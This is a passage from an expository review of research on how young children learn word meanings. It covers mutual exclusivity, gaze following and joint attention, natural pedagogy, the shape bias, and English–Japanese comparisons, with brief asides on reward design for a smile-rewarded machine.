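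The children chose the new object on 84 per cent of trials when the other object was familiar, and on 77 per cent when both objects were new. Children with larger vocabularies did better. Once the researchers took vocabulary into account, age no longer helped predict a child's score.

Children with larger vocabularies may score better partly because they are surer that a ball is called "ball" and can rule it out more confidently. That cannot explain why they also scored better in trials with two new objects, where the children had only just learned the name they needed to use. Children with larger vocabularies may have noticed from many examples that objects usually have one name, or they may process all speech faster. Measuring vocabulary alone cannot show which explanation is right.

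In their other experiment, Lewis and colleagues controlled what children heard. They showed 110 children aged two to four a pair of new objects and named one of them once, twice or three times ("Look at the dax"). They then used a second new word and asked for "the zot". Each additional naming multiplied the odds of choosing the unnamed object by about 1.6. According to their statistical model, a child of average age chose the unnamed object about half the time after one naming and about 70 per cent of the time after three.

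The researchers assigned children to these groups at random, so the extra namings must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that experience with a particular word strengthens the effect, but it doesn't show that experience creates the effect, because even an innate bias wouldn't help a child who had forgotten the name "dax".

### Rival explanations

Researchers agree about the effect much more than about its cause. The table sets out the main proposals, using the ball and the whisk.

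| Proposal | Why the child chooses the whisk | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Innate or early bias | The child assumes that an object has only one name, and the ball has one | The effect appears early and does not depend on what the speaker knows |
| Learned regularity | In the child's experience, objects have usually had one name | The effect grows with vocabulary and is weaker in multilingual children |
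| Elimination by logic | The dax is the ball or the whisk, and it isn't the ball | Children consider the ball before settling on the whisk |
| Inference about the speaker | Someone who meant the ball would have said "ball" | The effect extends beyond names and depends on what the speaker knows |
| Attraction to novelty | The new word goes with the newest object | Children choose the newer of two objects even if neither has a name |

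Some of these explanations are compatible. Elimination describes the steps of the child's reasoning but not the reason for ruling out the ball, which could be a bias, a learned regularity or an inference about the speaker. Markman has also suggested that the bias could come from a general preference for pairing things one to one, and so may not be specific to words.

Animal conditioning shows a similar preference, which psychologists call blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. If mutual exclusivity is related to blocking, a machine that learns from rewards might show something like it without any rule about words. That wouldn't necessarily help its designers, because a machine that already used smiles to predict its reward could be slow to learn anything about happiness.

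Learning models can produce mutual exclusivity without a built-in rule that each object has one name. As a simplified example, suppose that an object has two names, "dax" and "zot", which people use equally often. The chance of hearing only "dax" is then 1/2 after one naming and 1/8 after three. If "zot" names something else, people will always call this object "dax". A learner who starts by treating both possibilities as equally likely should therefore put the probability that "zot" names something else at 2/3 after one naming and 8/9 after three. Real models are more complicated, but Lewis and colleagues note that most of them predict stronger effects with more experience. The other theories can explain this growth only with further assumptions, for example that young children have the bias but fail to recall the familiar name in time.

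Children's own speech is hard to reconcile with a strict rule of one name per object. In *By any other name* (2001), 40 three- and four-year-olds learned new words for objects they could already name, and then produced more than two words per object on average. The number of words a child produced was unrelated to how strongly the child matched new words with unfamiliar objects. A child can evidently guess that "dax" means the whisk and still accept that a dog is an animal and a pet. Markman allows for this by treating the bias toward one name per object as a default.

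### Names and facts

If mutual exclusivity comes from an assumption that each object has only one name, it shouldn't apply to other information, since many facts can be true of the same object. Diesendruck and Markson used this prediction to test whether three-year-olds were instead reasoning about the speaker.

In their first study, the experimenter showed 32 children pairs of unfamiliar objects. Half the children heard a name for one object ("It's a zev") and then had to give a puppet "the jop". They chose the unnamed object on 82 per cent of trials. The other children heard a fact about one object, such as "My uncle gave this to me", and the experimenter then asked for "the one my cat likes to play with". Both facts could be true of the same object, but the children chose the other object on 73 per cent of trials. On the first trial, every child in both groups chose the object that the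 experimenter had not named or described.

Diesendruck and Markson think the children reasoned that the experimenter would have mentioned her uncle again if she had meant his present. But perhaps children prefer to attach only one piece of information of any kind to each object. To decide between these explanations, the researchers had to vary what the speaker knew.

They therefore introduced a puppet called Percy, who was inside his house when the experimenter named one of the objects. Percy then came out and asked for something with a different name. The children still chose the unnamed object on 78 per cent of trials, as if what Percy had heard made no difference. But when the experimenter asked afterwards, only 3 of the 16 children said that Percy did not know the names, so most seem to have assumed that everyone knows what things are called.

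A personal fact is different because a stranger has no way of knowing it. The final study repeated the procedure with 32 new children, using facts. When Percy had been in his house, where he could not hear the fact, children chose the other object on 50 per cent of trials, which is chance. When he had heard the fact and repeated it, they chose the other object on 65 per cent of trials. If children had only preferred one piece of information per object, the result would have been the same in both groups, so the difference is evidence that they considered what Percy knew.

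The evidence is weaker than it may seem. The 65 per cent result is well below the 82 per cent for names, and the two groups in the final study hardly differed on the first trial. The first study found no significant difference between names and facts, but with 16 children in each group it could easily have missed one. Diesendruck and Markson accept that children might use a special bias for names and reason about the speaker only for facts, and that the bias may operate in children younger than three.

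Another objection, noted by Lewis and colleagues, is that children with autism often have difficulty with social reasoning but still succeed at the task. This suggests that social reasoning may not be essential.

An experiment by Au and Glusman (1990) supports the idea that children expect speakers of a language to share its names for things. Four-year-olds learned a name for one of several unfamiliar objects. When a different adult asked for something with another name, almost all the children chose a different kind of object. But when they believed that the first name was English and the second Spanish, they chose at random. A rule of one name per object would not explain this difference, although a rule of one name per object in each language would.

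### Novelty, elimination and stress

The whisk is both nameless and new to the child, so a child who simply liked new things would also choose it. Bleijlevens and Behne (2024), in *Young Children and Adults Use Reasoning by Exclusion Rather Than Attraction to Novelty*, separated these two explanations in an online experiment with 75 two- and three-year-olds and 112 adults. Some participants had the usual choice between a familiar object and a new one. The others chose between two nameless objects, one new and one that had already moved across the screen for 32 seconds in total.

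Both children and adults usually chose the new object when the other was familiar. When neither object had a name, they chose at random and the children's eye movements showed no preference, so novelty alone was not enough to guide their choices.

Bleijlevens and Behne also looked for signs that children were ruling out the familiar object. Halberda had found in later work that three- and four-year-olds often double-check. If they are already looking at the new object when they hear "dax", they look at the familiar one and then back. Children who simply matched new words with new objects would have no reason to look away. Bleijlevens and Behne found more double-checking when children heard a new word than when they heard a familiar one, but only if one of the objects had a known name. The difference became clear at about 2.4 years of age.

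Children show mutual exclusivity roughly a year before that, so younger ones may be doing something simpler, such as avoiding an object whose name they know. Even the double-checks do not prove that older children reason strictly by logic, because a child who thought "probably not the ball, so probably the whisk" would move their eyes in the same way.

A more recent proposal is that speakers indicate when a new word contrasts with a familiar one. In English, they can do this by stressing the new word, as in "Show me the DAX". Linguists call this focus. *Why Do Children Think Words Are Mutually Exclusive?* reports three experiments with a total of 106 two-year-olds. The children showed mutual exclusivity only when the speaker put focus on the new word. Without focus, they understood the word as another name for the familiar object.

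Adults naturally stress a word when they introduce it, so experimenters may often have given children this cue unintentionally. If the result holds up, much of children's apparent bias may be a response to information in the speech. Children would still have to know what the stress means, but two-year-olds could have learned that from earlier conversations.

### Choosing and remembering

All these experiments test whether children can work out what a speaker means at that moment, but to learn the word, children also have to remember the answer. Horst and Samuelson (2008) tested whether they do in four experiments, reported in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*. Two-year-olds heard a new name and chose among familiar and new objects. Five minutes later, the researchers tested whether the children still knew which object the name belonged to. They controlled for how familiar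 the objects in this later test were, so that children could not succeed just by choosing the newest one.

The children were excellent at choosing the right object at first but very poor at remembering its name. In one experiment, the adult also named the objects directly after the children had chosen. This helped the children remember the names, but only the first four of the session.

Other studies have found much better memory. In an experiment by Carey and Bartlett (1978), a teacher asked three-year-olds to bring "the chromium" tray, "not the red one". The trays differed only in colour, and the one she wanted was olive green. Many of the children still knew something about the word a week or more later. Markson and Bloom (1997) found that children could remember a new word after a month.

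The tasks differed in ways that could explain this. In *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, Spiegel and Halberda (2011) report that the children in Carey and Bartlett's study were older and had only one word to learn, whereas those in Horst and Samuelson's encountered eight. Horst and Samuelson suggest that the new names compete with one another in memory. Lewis and colleagues add that the studies with good results gave children extra help, such as a clear contrast between two objects or a chance to get to know the object beforehand.

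Bleijlevens and Behne tested memory again after a five-and-a-half-minute cartoon. Children had to pick out the object they had chosen earlier from a set of four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They did better than that, but not consistently. Some researchers conclude that choosing and learning are largely separate processes. On this view, a child uses whatever information is available to respond to a request, while the lasting link between word and object builds up slowly over many occasions. A successful guess might then contribute only a little to learning the word.

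How well children remember a new word may also depend on how they worked out its meaning. Bleijlevens, Contier and Behne (2023) found that children could choose the right object when the social context made clear what the speaker meant, but not from novelty alone. With that context, they were also more certain of their choice and remembered the new words later.

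## Experiments on gaze, joint attention and the speaker's intention

A child who chooses the whisk over the ball relies on words already learned, so a child who knows very few words needs other help. The obvious source is the speaker. If the child can tell what the speaker is attending to, most other things in the room become unlikely referents.

But a child might also do well while ignoring the speaker. Parents often name whatever the child is already looking at, so linking each new word to that thing would often be right. To tell these strategies apart, researchers have to make the speaker and the child look at different things.

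### Naming the other toy

Baldwin (1991) tested 64 infants aged 16 to 19 months, who heard new names for unfamiliar toys in two situations. In follow-in labelling, the experimenter looked at and named the toy the infant was already looking at. In discrepant labelling, the experimenter looked at and named a different toy while the infant's attention was still on the first.

When the experimenter later asked for the toys by name, infants who had heard discrepant labelling showed no tendency to choose the toy they had been looking at when they heard the word. They should have made this mistake if infants learn a word by connecting the sound with whatever they are looking at. They did learn the names from follow-in labelling, so they were capable of learning words in the experiment.

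An infant can avoid a mistake without learning the word, however. In *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference* (1993), Baldwin tested 48 infants in three groups, aged 14 to 15, 16 to 17 and 18 to 19 months. Half were asked questions such as "Where's the peri?" and the other half were asked which toy they liked. The second question was a control, because an adult's gaze might make a toy more attractive, and an infant could then choose it without having learned its name. The oldest infants attached the word to the experimenter's toy even after discrepant labelling, and the control showed that they were not just choosing a favourite.

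These results count against the simplest kind of learning by co-occurrence, but a slightly more complicated kind could still explain them. An infant who hears a voice, looks up and follows the speaker's gaze will soon be looking at the right toy, and could connect the word with it then. In another of Baldwin's experiments, the adult said the new word while looking into a bucket that hid the toy from the infants, who then saw a different toy before they saw that one. When the adult asked "Can you get me the modi?", they still chose the toy from the bucket the adult had looked into 67 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

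Baldwin took this as evidence that infants understand looking as a sign of what the speaker means. Samuelson and her colleagues have since argued that memory for places is enough to explain the result. An infant could connect the word with the place where the adult was looking, and then with the toy that came from there. Samuelson's group built a computer model that works this way.

On either account, the infant uses the direction of the adult's gaze. The smile-rewarded machine has no comparable cue to what its reward refers to, only the moment at which the reward arrives, so it is like an infant who hears a word but cannot see the speaker.

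### A search and a new toy

Adults also name things they are not looking at. A parent may say "Let's find your shoes" and look in three places before finding them. Tomasello and Barton (1994), in *Learning Words in Nonostensive Contexts*, tested whether 24-month-olds could learn a word this way. In one of their four studies, an adult said "Let's find the toma" and went to a row of buckets. She took out unfamiliar objects, frowning at each and putting it back, until she found one that pleased her. The children learned that this last object was the toma.

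The adult was not looking at any of the objects when she said the word. After saying it, she looked at several and rejected some before finding the one she wanted. The children could not have worked out which object she meant from her gaze or the timing. They had to recognise that she was searching for something and notice when she stopped.

A child might still have used a simpler rule, such as "the word goes with whatever makes the adult smile". Akhtar and Tomasello (1996) tested a case in which the adult never smiled. Two-year-olds first learned where several toys were kept. The adult then used a new word to name the toy she was going to fetch, but the toy barn that held it was locked, and she looked disappointed. The children learned the word even though they did not see the toy again until the test.

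An experiment with verbs gave a similar result. Tomasello and Barton had an adult announce an action with a new verb and then do one thing by accident and another on purpose. Children took the verb to name the deliberate action.

In *The role of discourse novelty in early word learning* (1996), Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello asked whether children also consider what a speaker has already seen. Two-year-olds and two adults played with three nameless objects. The objects then went into a clear box with a fourth, and the adults looked at the box and excitedly said a new word. The children took the word to name the fourth object, perhaps because it was new to them too.

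The second study removed that explanation. The children played with the fourth object while the adults were out of the room, so it was new only to the adults. The children still learned the word as its name. They appeared to have kept track of what the adults knew and reasoned that people get excited about things that are new to them. These children were a year younger than those who took account of what Percy the puppet had heard.

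### Is memory enough?

Samuelson and Smith (1998), in *Memory and attention make smart word learning*, offered a much simpler explanation. In the second study, the children played with three objects while the adults were there and with the fourth while the adults were away. This change could have made the fourth object more memorable, whatever the children thought the adults knew.

Samuelson and Smith tested this with 48 children aged 18 to 28 months. No adult left the room. The children played with three objects in one place and with the fourth at a special table covered with a glittery cloth. All four then went into a box at the original place, and the adult named something in it without indicating which object she meant. The children again tended to choose the fourth object, although the adult had seen all of them. They concluded that general processes of memory and attention can produce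 behaviour that looks like insight into other minds.

Their experiment shows that children can make this choice without tracking the adult's knowledge, but not that the children in the earlier study failed to track it. The special table also has a social meaning, since an adult who carries one toy to a decorated table seems to think that toy is special. Diesendruck, Markson and colleagues (2004) therefore varied whether the move looked deliberate. Two-year-olds favoured the fourth object when the adult had taken it to the table on purpose, but not when it ended up there by accident. The object's surroundings changed in both cases, so that change cannot be the whole explanation. However, an accident may distract children, and it is hard to make two events equally memorable.

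Pomiechowska and Csibra (2022), in *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds*, compared two actions that both draw attention to an object. Infants saw a person either point at or grasp one of two unfamiliar objects, and then heard a new word. They attached the word to that object after pointing, but after grasping they did so only if the person had first signalled that she was addressing them. Attention alone would not explain the difference, but past experience might, because one-year-olds have probably heard objects named much more often while someone was pointing than while someone was picking things up.

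The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. Samuelson and McMurray describe a growing agreement that word learning depends on general processes suited to richly structured experience. A child could use such processes to learn what people usually mean when they search for something, point or sound excited. The remaining dispute is about how much two-year-olds understand of the speaker's mind, which is poorly measured by whether they choose the right toy.

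### From the interesting toy to the speaker's toy

Hollich, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2000) tested whether infants link a name to the object that attracts their attention or to the one the speaker looks at. They showed infants a colourful, interesting toy and a dull one. The experimenter looked at one toy and named it. Later, both toys appeared side by side, and the researchers measured which one the infants looked at when they heard the name.

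At 24 months, children learned the name whether the experimenter had looked at the interesting toy or the dull one. At 19 months they could do this too, but the interesting toy still attracted them. The 12-month-olds learned the name only when the experimenter had looked at the interesting toy. When she named the dull one, they did not reliably attach the name to either. Pruden and colleagues (2006) later found that 10-month-olds attached the word to the interesting toy even when the speaker was looking at the dull one, the kind of mistake that Baldwin's older infants avoided.

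Infants seem to rely first on what catches their own attention and only later on what the speaker is attending to. Hollich and colleagues suggest that infants have several kinds of cue from early on and change how much weight they give to each. With experience, they find that a speaker's gaze is a better guide to a word's meaning than an object's brightness or movement.

Meylan and Bergelson (2021), in *Learning through processing*, note that infants begin to understand common words at about six to nine months, before they understand other people's intentions. They propose that infants learn these words, mainly names for concrete things, by laborious association, and that understanding improves sharply later as social insight and other abilities develop. Luchkina and Waxman (2021) date the beginnings of verbal reference to around the first birthday. Verbal reference is a three-way link between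 a word, the thing it refers to and a mental representation of that thing, which lets people talk about things that are not present. If these timelines are right, reading intentions cannot explain how children learn their first words, though it may explain why they learn later ones more easily.

### Faces and eyes in the first days

Intent-reading develops late enough that infants could have learned it, but some preferences that might support it appear very early. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) tested newborns with a median age of nine minutes and found that they turned further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. Farroni and colleagues (2002) showed pairs of faces to infants two to five days old, who looked longer at the face that looked straight at them than at the one looking to the side.

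Direct gaze also affects what newborns remember. Guellai and Streri (2011), in *Cues for Early Social Skills*, showed 24 newborns videos of an unfamiliar person talking, either looking at them or looking away. They then showed photographs of that person and a stranger. The newborns looked longer at the person they had seen before, but only if that person had looked at them.

The preference for face-like patterns appears early enough to be a good candidate for an innate mechanism. The case for an innate preference for direct gaze is weaker, because an infant a few days old has already spent hours being held and fed by people looking down at it.

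Neither preference amounts to following gaze. Farroni and colleagues (2004) did find that newborns notice an object faster when a face has just moved its eyes towards that side. But this happens only when newborns can see the eyes move, as Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*. Newborns may just be tracking the movement, which leaves their own eyes closer to the object.

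### Natural pedagogy

Csibra and Gergely have proposed that infants are prepared from birth to learn from people who address them. Their theory, called natural pedagogy, emphasizes three "ostensive" signals, which indicate that someone means to communicate: eye contact, prompt responses to what the baby does, and the high, sing-song speech that adults use with babies. In their account, an infant who detects one of these signals expects the adult to refer to something, and so looks where the adult looks next. The infant also expects to learn about a kind of thing, not only about the object in view.

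If the theory is correct, infants have built-in help with two parts of the problem of reference. The speaker's gaze would help them find the object, and expecting to learn something general would encourage them to extend the object's name to other objects of the same kind.

Infants do respond to some of these signals. Zettersten, Cox and colleagues (2024) found that infants' preference for infant-directed speech was consistent across a large multi-laboratory study and a meta-analysis of earlier work. The controversial claim is that infants follow gaze because they take such signals to mean that someone is communicating.

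Senju and Csibra (2008) tested whether six-month-olds follow a person's gaze more readily when she first signals that she is addressing them. A woman on a screen either looked up at the infant or had a lively animation covering her face, and then turned towards one of two toys. The infants followed her gaze after eye contact but not after the animation. They also followed it after infant-directed speech. Hernik and Broesch found that infants in Vanuatu, where parents and infants interact face to face less often than in Western countries, also followed gaze after infant-directed speech, but not after speech in the tone adults use with one another.

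Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, suspected that any striking human action would lead infants to follow a person's gaze. They showed 22 six-month-olds videos in which a woman looked at the infant, nodded, shivered while looking down, or did nothing special before she turned to a toy. The infants followed her gaze after she shivered, which communicates nothing, just as they did after eye contact. They did not follow it when she had done nothing special, and in that case they had also spent less time looking at her head, about 1.2 seconds compared with 1.5.

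The evidence from this study is fairly weak. Szufnarowska and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, and found p = 0.022 for eye contact and 0.027 for shivering. With the more usual two-sided test, shivering would narrowly miss the 0.05 threshold. A larger study by Gredebäck, Astor and Fawcett (2018), *Gaze Following Is Not Dependent on Ostensive Cues*, found that six-month-olds followed gaze in every condition, even with no signal beforehand. However, Ishikawa and Itakura then found that ten-month-olds followed gaze above chance only after eye contact.

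| Study | Age | After an ostensive signal | After another event | After no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senju and Csibra | 6 months | followed | did not follow | not compared |
| Hernik and Broesch (Vanuatu) | 5 to 7 months | followed | did not follow | not compared |
| Szufnarowska and colleagues | 6 months | followed | followed | did not follow |
| Gredebäck, Astor and Fawcett | 6 months | followed | followed | followed |
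| Ishikawa and Itakura | 10 months | followed | did not follow | did not follow |

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists Gredebäck, Astor and Fawcett's study as a successful replication of Szufnarowska and colleagues. That is true of the main conclusion, that gaze following does not require ostensive signals. But the two studies got different results in the condition with no signal, and attention had seemed important because of the comparison with that condition.

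All five studies support the claim that infants follow gaze after an ostensive signal, but they conflict on whether other signals also work. This casts doubt on the strict form of the theory, in which only ostensive signals work, though a weaker form remains possible. Ishikawa and Itakura found that eye contact raised infants' heart rate, and that infants with a higher heart rate were more likely to follow gaze whether or not there had been eye contact. Eye contact may therefore help by making infants more alert, without conveying anything about the speaker's intentions.

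### Learning to look where others look

The main alternative is that infants learn to follow gaze because it pays. Adults tend to look at things that infants also find interesting, such as moving hands, toys and other people. An infant who looks the same way will often see something good. Moore and Corkum put this idea forward in 1994, and Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006), in *Gaze following*, turned it into a computer model. It has four ingredients:

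- perceptual skills and preferences, including an interest in faces and the ability to tell which way a head is turned;
- reward-driven learning, which makes actions more likely if they have led to rewarding sights;
- habituation, by which a sight becomes less rewarding the longer the infant looks at it;
- a caregiver who tends to look at things the infant finds interesting.

Triesch and colleagues argue that infants have all of these by about three months, before they follow gaze reliably. The ingredients work together as follows:

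1. The infant and the caregiver look at each other, because the infant finds faces rewarding.
2. The caregiver turns towards an object. The infant is getting used to the caregiver's face, so looking elsewhere becomes more attractive.
3. The infant looks away, sometimes by chance in the same direction as the caregiver.
4. The infant sees something interesting there. This reward makes it slightly more likely that the infant will look in that direction the next time the caregiver's head is turned that way.

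In the simulation, the space around the two is divided into ten regions, and one of them contains an interesting object. The object moves from time to time, and whenever it does, the caregiver looks at its new place with a probability of 0.75. A first look at the object or at the caregiver's face brings a reward of 1, and an empty region brings 0. The reward for a fresh sight then falls with time t according to

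reward = R × e^(−βt),

where R is the initial reward and β is the speed of habituation.

The simulated infant keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every action it calculates how far the result differed from the estimate,

δ = r + γQ(next situation, next action) − Q(situation, action),

and adds a small fraction of δ to the old estimate. Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The fraction in the simulation was 0.0025, so a single lucky look changes very little. Over thousands of looks, the difference becomes large. If the caregiver is looking at a region, the object is there about three times in four. For any other particular region, the chance is about 3 per cent.

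The simulated infant first learned to keep looking back at the caregiver, and then slowly to follow her gaze. Without habituation, it still learned, but very slowly, because it spent most of its time looking at her face. When the caregiver looked at the object only a quarter of the time, the infant hardly learned at all.

Changing the rewards had a surprising effect:

| Reward for the caregiver's face | Reward for the object | Time spent looking at the caregiver | Time spent looking at the object |
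|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49% | 14% |
| −1 | 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 51% | 5% |

An infant that dislikes faces rarely looks at the caregiver, so it rarely finds out where she is looking. An infant that likes faces far more than anything else has little reason to care what it sees when it looks away from her. In both cases, gaze following develops late or not at all. The infant that disliked faces did slowly learn which way to look for each position of the caregiver's head, but it seldom used this knowledge because it had to look at her first. Triesch and colleagues compare this to a report that autistic children can follow gaze when asked but rarely do so unprompted.

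The model matters for reward design because the infant in it learns to follow gaze from experience, without being rewarded for gaze following itself. It is rewarded only for seeing faces and interesting sights, which a fairly crude detector could recognise. But the rewards have to be balanced, and the infant needs a caregiver whose interests overlap with its own.

### Tests of the learning account

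A simulation can show that certain ingredients are sufficient, but not that real infants use them. Corkum and Moore (1998) tried to teach gaze following to eight-month-olds by showing them an interesting sight whenever they looked the same way as an adult. The infants learned to do this, but teaching them to look the opposite way was harder, although the reward was the same. If reward were all that mattered, both rules should be equally easy to learn. Triesch and colleagues reply that a turning head naturally pulls the eyes in its own direction, and that some of the infants may already have been able to follow gaze.

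Silverstein and colleagues tested a more specific prediction, that infants learn to follow sideways looks before looks up or down. Nagai and others had trained a robot to follow a person's gaze by correcting its errors, and it learned in this order because the images it received varied more from side to side, which gave it more to learn from. An infant who followed gaze because of an inborn grasp of communication would have no obvious reason to learn in the same order.

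The infants saw a face surrounded by four copies of the same object, and the eyes then moved towards one of them. When 12-month-olds looked at the objects, 34 per cent of their looking was at the correct one if it was to the side, and 18 per cent if it was above or below. Chance was 25 per cent. Six-month-olds showed no reliable gaze following in any direction. The 18-month-olds did no better than the 12-month-olds, so the experiment did not find the age at which infants master following gaze up or down.

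This supports the learning account, with some reservations. The infants saw still photographs in which only the eyes moved, and infants respond much better when the whole head turns. The white of the eye also makes sideways movements easier to see. Silverstein and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because infants did worst with upward looks, which show more white than downward ones. They accept that an infant who learned to follow gaze through reward might also understand intentions.

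In other studies, too, the skill developed gradually. Tang and colleagues (2023) found that infants did not reliably follow an adult's attention until after six months, and then did so slowly more from seven to twelve months. *The Development of Gaze Following in Monolingual and Bilingual Infants* reports a study of 93 infants aged six to nine months and 229 aged 12 to 15 months, in 11 laboratories in eight countries. The older infants followed gaze faster and more accurately. Monolingual and bilingual infants performed similarly, although the researchers had expected bilingual infants to follow gaze more because mutual exclusivity is less useful to them. A learning account predicts gradual improvement, but an innate ability could also improve as vision and attention mature.

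Infants follow the turns of some objects as well as the gaze of people. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, put 83 twelve-month-olds in front of either an adult stranger or a soft brown object the size of a dog. After a minute, the person or object turned 45 degrees to one side. Infants followed the object's turn if it had a face or if it had responded to what they did. Following a faceless object that responds fits natural pedagogy well, because prompt responses are one of that theory's three signals. Triesch and colleagues can explain this only by assuming that such an object activates the same brain cells as a turning head.

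Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020), in *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, combined the two accounts in a model where infants learn to follow gaze through reward, and eye contact speeds up the learning by making them more alert. After about 1,750 trials, the simulated infant followed gaze roughly 75 per cent of the time, with or without eye contact. Real infants might therefore differ between experiments because they have had different amounts of practice. However, the model assumes that looking at the same thing as another person is rewarding, and does not explain why.

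A complete account of gaze following would not fully explain joint attention, which also requires each person to be aware that the other is attending to the same thing. The simulated infants only use head direction to find interesting sights. Real infants may begin similarly. Woodward (2003) found that infants can follow a person's gaze before they understand that gaze connects the person with the object.

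## Comparisons across experience, languages, populations and species

Improvement with age cannot show whether a constraint is innate, since older children have both more mature brains and more experience. It helps to compare learners of similar age who have had different experiences, or learners born with different abilities.

### Teaching toddlers the shape bias

Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object name learning provides on-the-job training for attention*, tested whether learning names could produce the shape bias. They propose that the bias develops in four steps:

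1. The child learns names for particular objects, such as "ball" for several balls and "cup" for several cups.
2. The child notices what the objects with one name have in common. Balls are round, and cups are cup-shaped.
3. After learning several such names, the child notices that objects with the same name usually have the same shape.
4. The child then pays attention to shape on hearing any new name, and so learns new names faster.

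Their first experiment began with 16 children aged 17 months, who were too young to extend new names reliably by shape. Eight came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and played with four pairs of unusual objects, which the experimenter called "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". The two objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in size, colour and material. The experimenter named each object at least ten times in five minutes of play, and also showed the child an object of a different shape and said it was not a wif. The other eight children had no training.

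All the children then took two tests. In the first, the experimenter named a training object and asked for another, offering three new objects that matched it in shape, colour or texture. The second used only new names and objects, so children could succeed only if they had learned something about names in general.

A second experiment, with 24 more children, tested which parts of the training mattered. One group received the original training. A second group played with the same pairs but heard no names, and a third heard names for pairs that matched in colour or texture instead of shape. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched in shape. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

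| Group (8 children in each) | Training objects | New objects with new names |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: names for pairs with the same shape | 88% | 70% |
| First experiment: no training | 36% | 34% |
| Second experiment: names for pairs with the same shape | 66% | 65% |
| Second experiment: same pairs, no names | 62% | 32% |
| Second experiment: names for pairs with the same colour or texture | chose the trained colour or texture (67%) | 34% |

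Only the children who had heard names for pairs with the same shape went on to extend new names by shape. The children who heard no names still learned that shape mattered for the training objects, but they did not apply this to new ones, so they apparently needed to hear names during training to learn to extend new names by shape.

The training also affected what children learned at home. In the first experiment, parents filled in a vocabulary checklist at the start and again in the eighth week. The trained children gained an average of 41 names for objects and the others 14, although the two groups gained similar numbers of other words. In the second experiment, children trained on shape learned object names faster than children in the colour and texture group, whose parents had watched just as much naming. This makes it less likely that the trained children in the first experiment learned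 more object names only because their parents had watched the training and started naming more things at home.

Smith and colleagues assigned children to the groups at random, so this is good evidence that experience can produce a shape bias. However, the groups were small, and parents supplied the vocabulary figures. The training pairs also matched in shape more closely than most things with the same name do. Children can learn the bias this way, but they may normally acquire it differently. They must also start with some ability to perceive shape, although Smith and colleagues think learning categories might help children to separate shape from other properties.

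In *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, Abdelrahim and Frank combined 71 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.55, less than half the size of the mutual exclusivity effect. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true effect may be smaller. The bias did not grow reliably with age, which is surprising if children learn it from their vocabulary. But only about an eighth of the data came from children under two, the age at which Smith and colleagues expect the bias to develop, and the tasks varied so much that a trend would be hard to detect.

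The toddlers had to compare several names to learn this bias, so the machine whose only kind of reward is smiles could not learn a similar bias from that reward.

### English and Japanese

Soja and colleagues found that two-year-olds treat objects and substances differently before they master the grammar of "a cup" and "some sand". But the children were learning English, so they had been hearing that grammar all their lives. Japanese is a better test of Quine's idea, because its grammar does not distinguish count nouns from mass nouns.

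Imai and Gentner (1997), in *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, therefore compared English and Japanese speakers. They tested children in early and late toddlerhood (both groups aged two), four-year-olds and adults. Each participant heard a new name for something and chose between an item of the same shape and one of the same material. The English wording avoided any grammatical clue, as in "Look at this dax". There were three types of item:

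- complex objects with a definite function, such as a lemon juicer;
- simple solid objects, such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax;
- substances in distinctive arrangements, such as sand in the shape of an S.

At every age, speakers of both languages treated complex objects differently from substances. Even the youngest Japanese children did so, although they had never heard grammar that marked the difference. This is strong evidence against Quine's proposal.

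English and Japanese speakers differed in the less clear cases. English speakers extended the name of a simple object to things of the same shape, whereas Japanese children chose shape and material about equally often and Japanese adults preferred material. For substances, Japanese speakers chose the same material, while English speakers had no clear preference.

The two groups may see a lump of wax differently, or they may only interpret a new word differently. Imai and Mazuka (2007), in *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology*, tested this by repeating the task without the new word, asking participants only what was "the same". In another study, they gave English speakers a new word as either a count noun or a mass noun. The table shows how often people chose the item with the same shape, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

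| Participants | Complex objects | Simple objects | Substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese four-year-olds, no word | 63% | 30% | 9% |
| English-speaking four-year-olds, no word | 57% | 45% | 32% |
| English-speaking four-year-olds, count noun | 89% | 84% | 41% |
| English-speaking four-year-olds, mass noun | 59% | 46% | 20% |
| Japanese adults, no word | 80% | 27% | 17% |
| English-speaking adults, no word | 95% | 73% | 50% |
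| English-speaking adults, count noun | 93% | 79% | 50% |
| English-speaking adults, mass noun | 48% | 15% | 13% |

For simple objects, English-speaking children chose shape much more often when they heard a count noun than when they heard a mass noun or no word. Much of the difference between the languages may therefore come from what speakers expect a noun to mean. English-speaking and Japanese adults also differed when they heard no word, so many years of speaking a language may affect how people group things more generally. The children's choices varied a great deal, and the task without words had only 14 children in each group, so the gap between 45 and 30 per cent is not reliable.

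A study by Barner, Inagaki and Li (2009) also suggests that the shape bias depends on how people interpret words. English-Mandarin bilinguals showed the bias when tested in English but not when tested in Mandarin, though they presumably saw the objects the same way each time.

Imai and Mazuka conclude that all children distinguish objects from substances and that this distinction guides early word learning, while language influences how children classify the cases in between.

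### The Tsimane'

American and Japanese children both grow up surrounded by manufactured goods. A cup can be red or blue, metal or plastic, but it has to be cup-shaped to work as a cup. Shape is often a poorer guide to natural things, because colour and material also matter for telling plants, fruits and stones apart.

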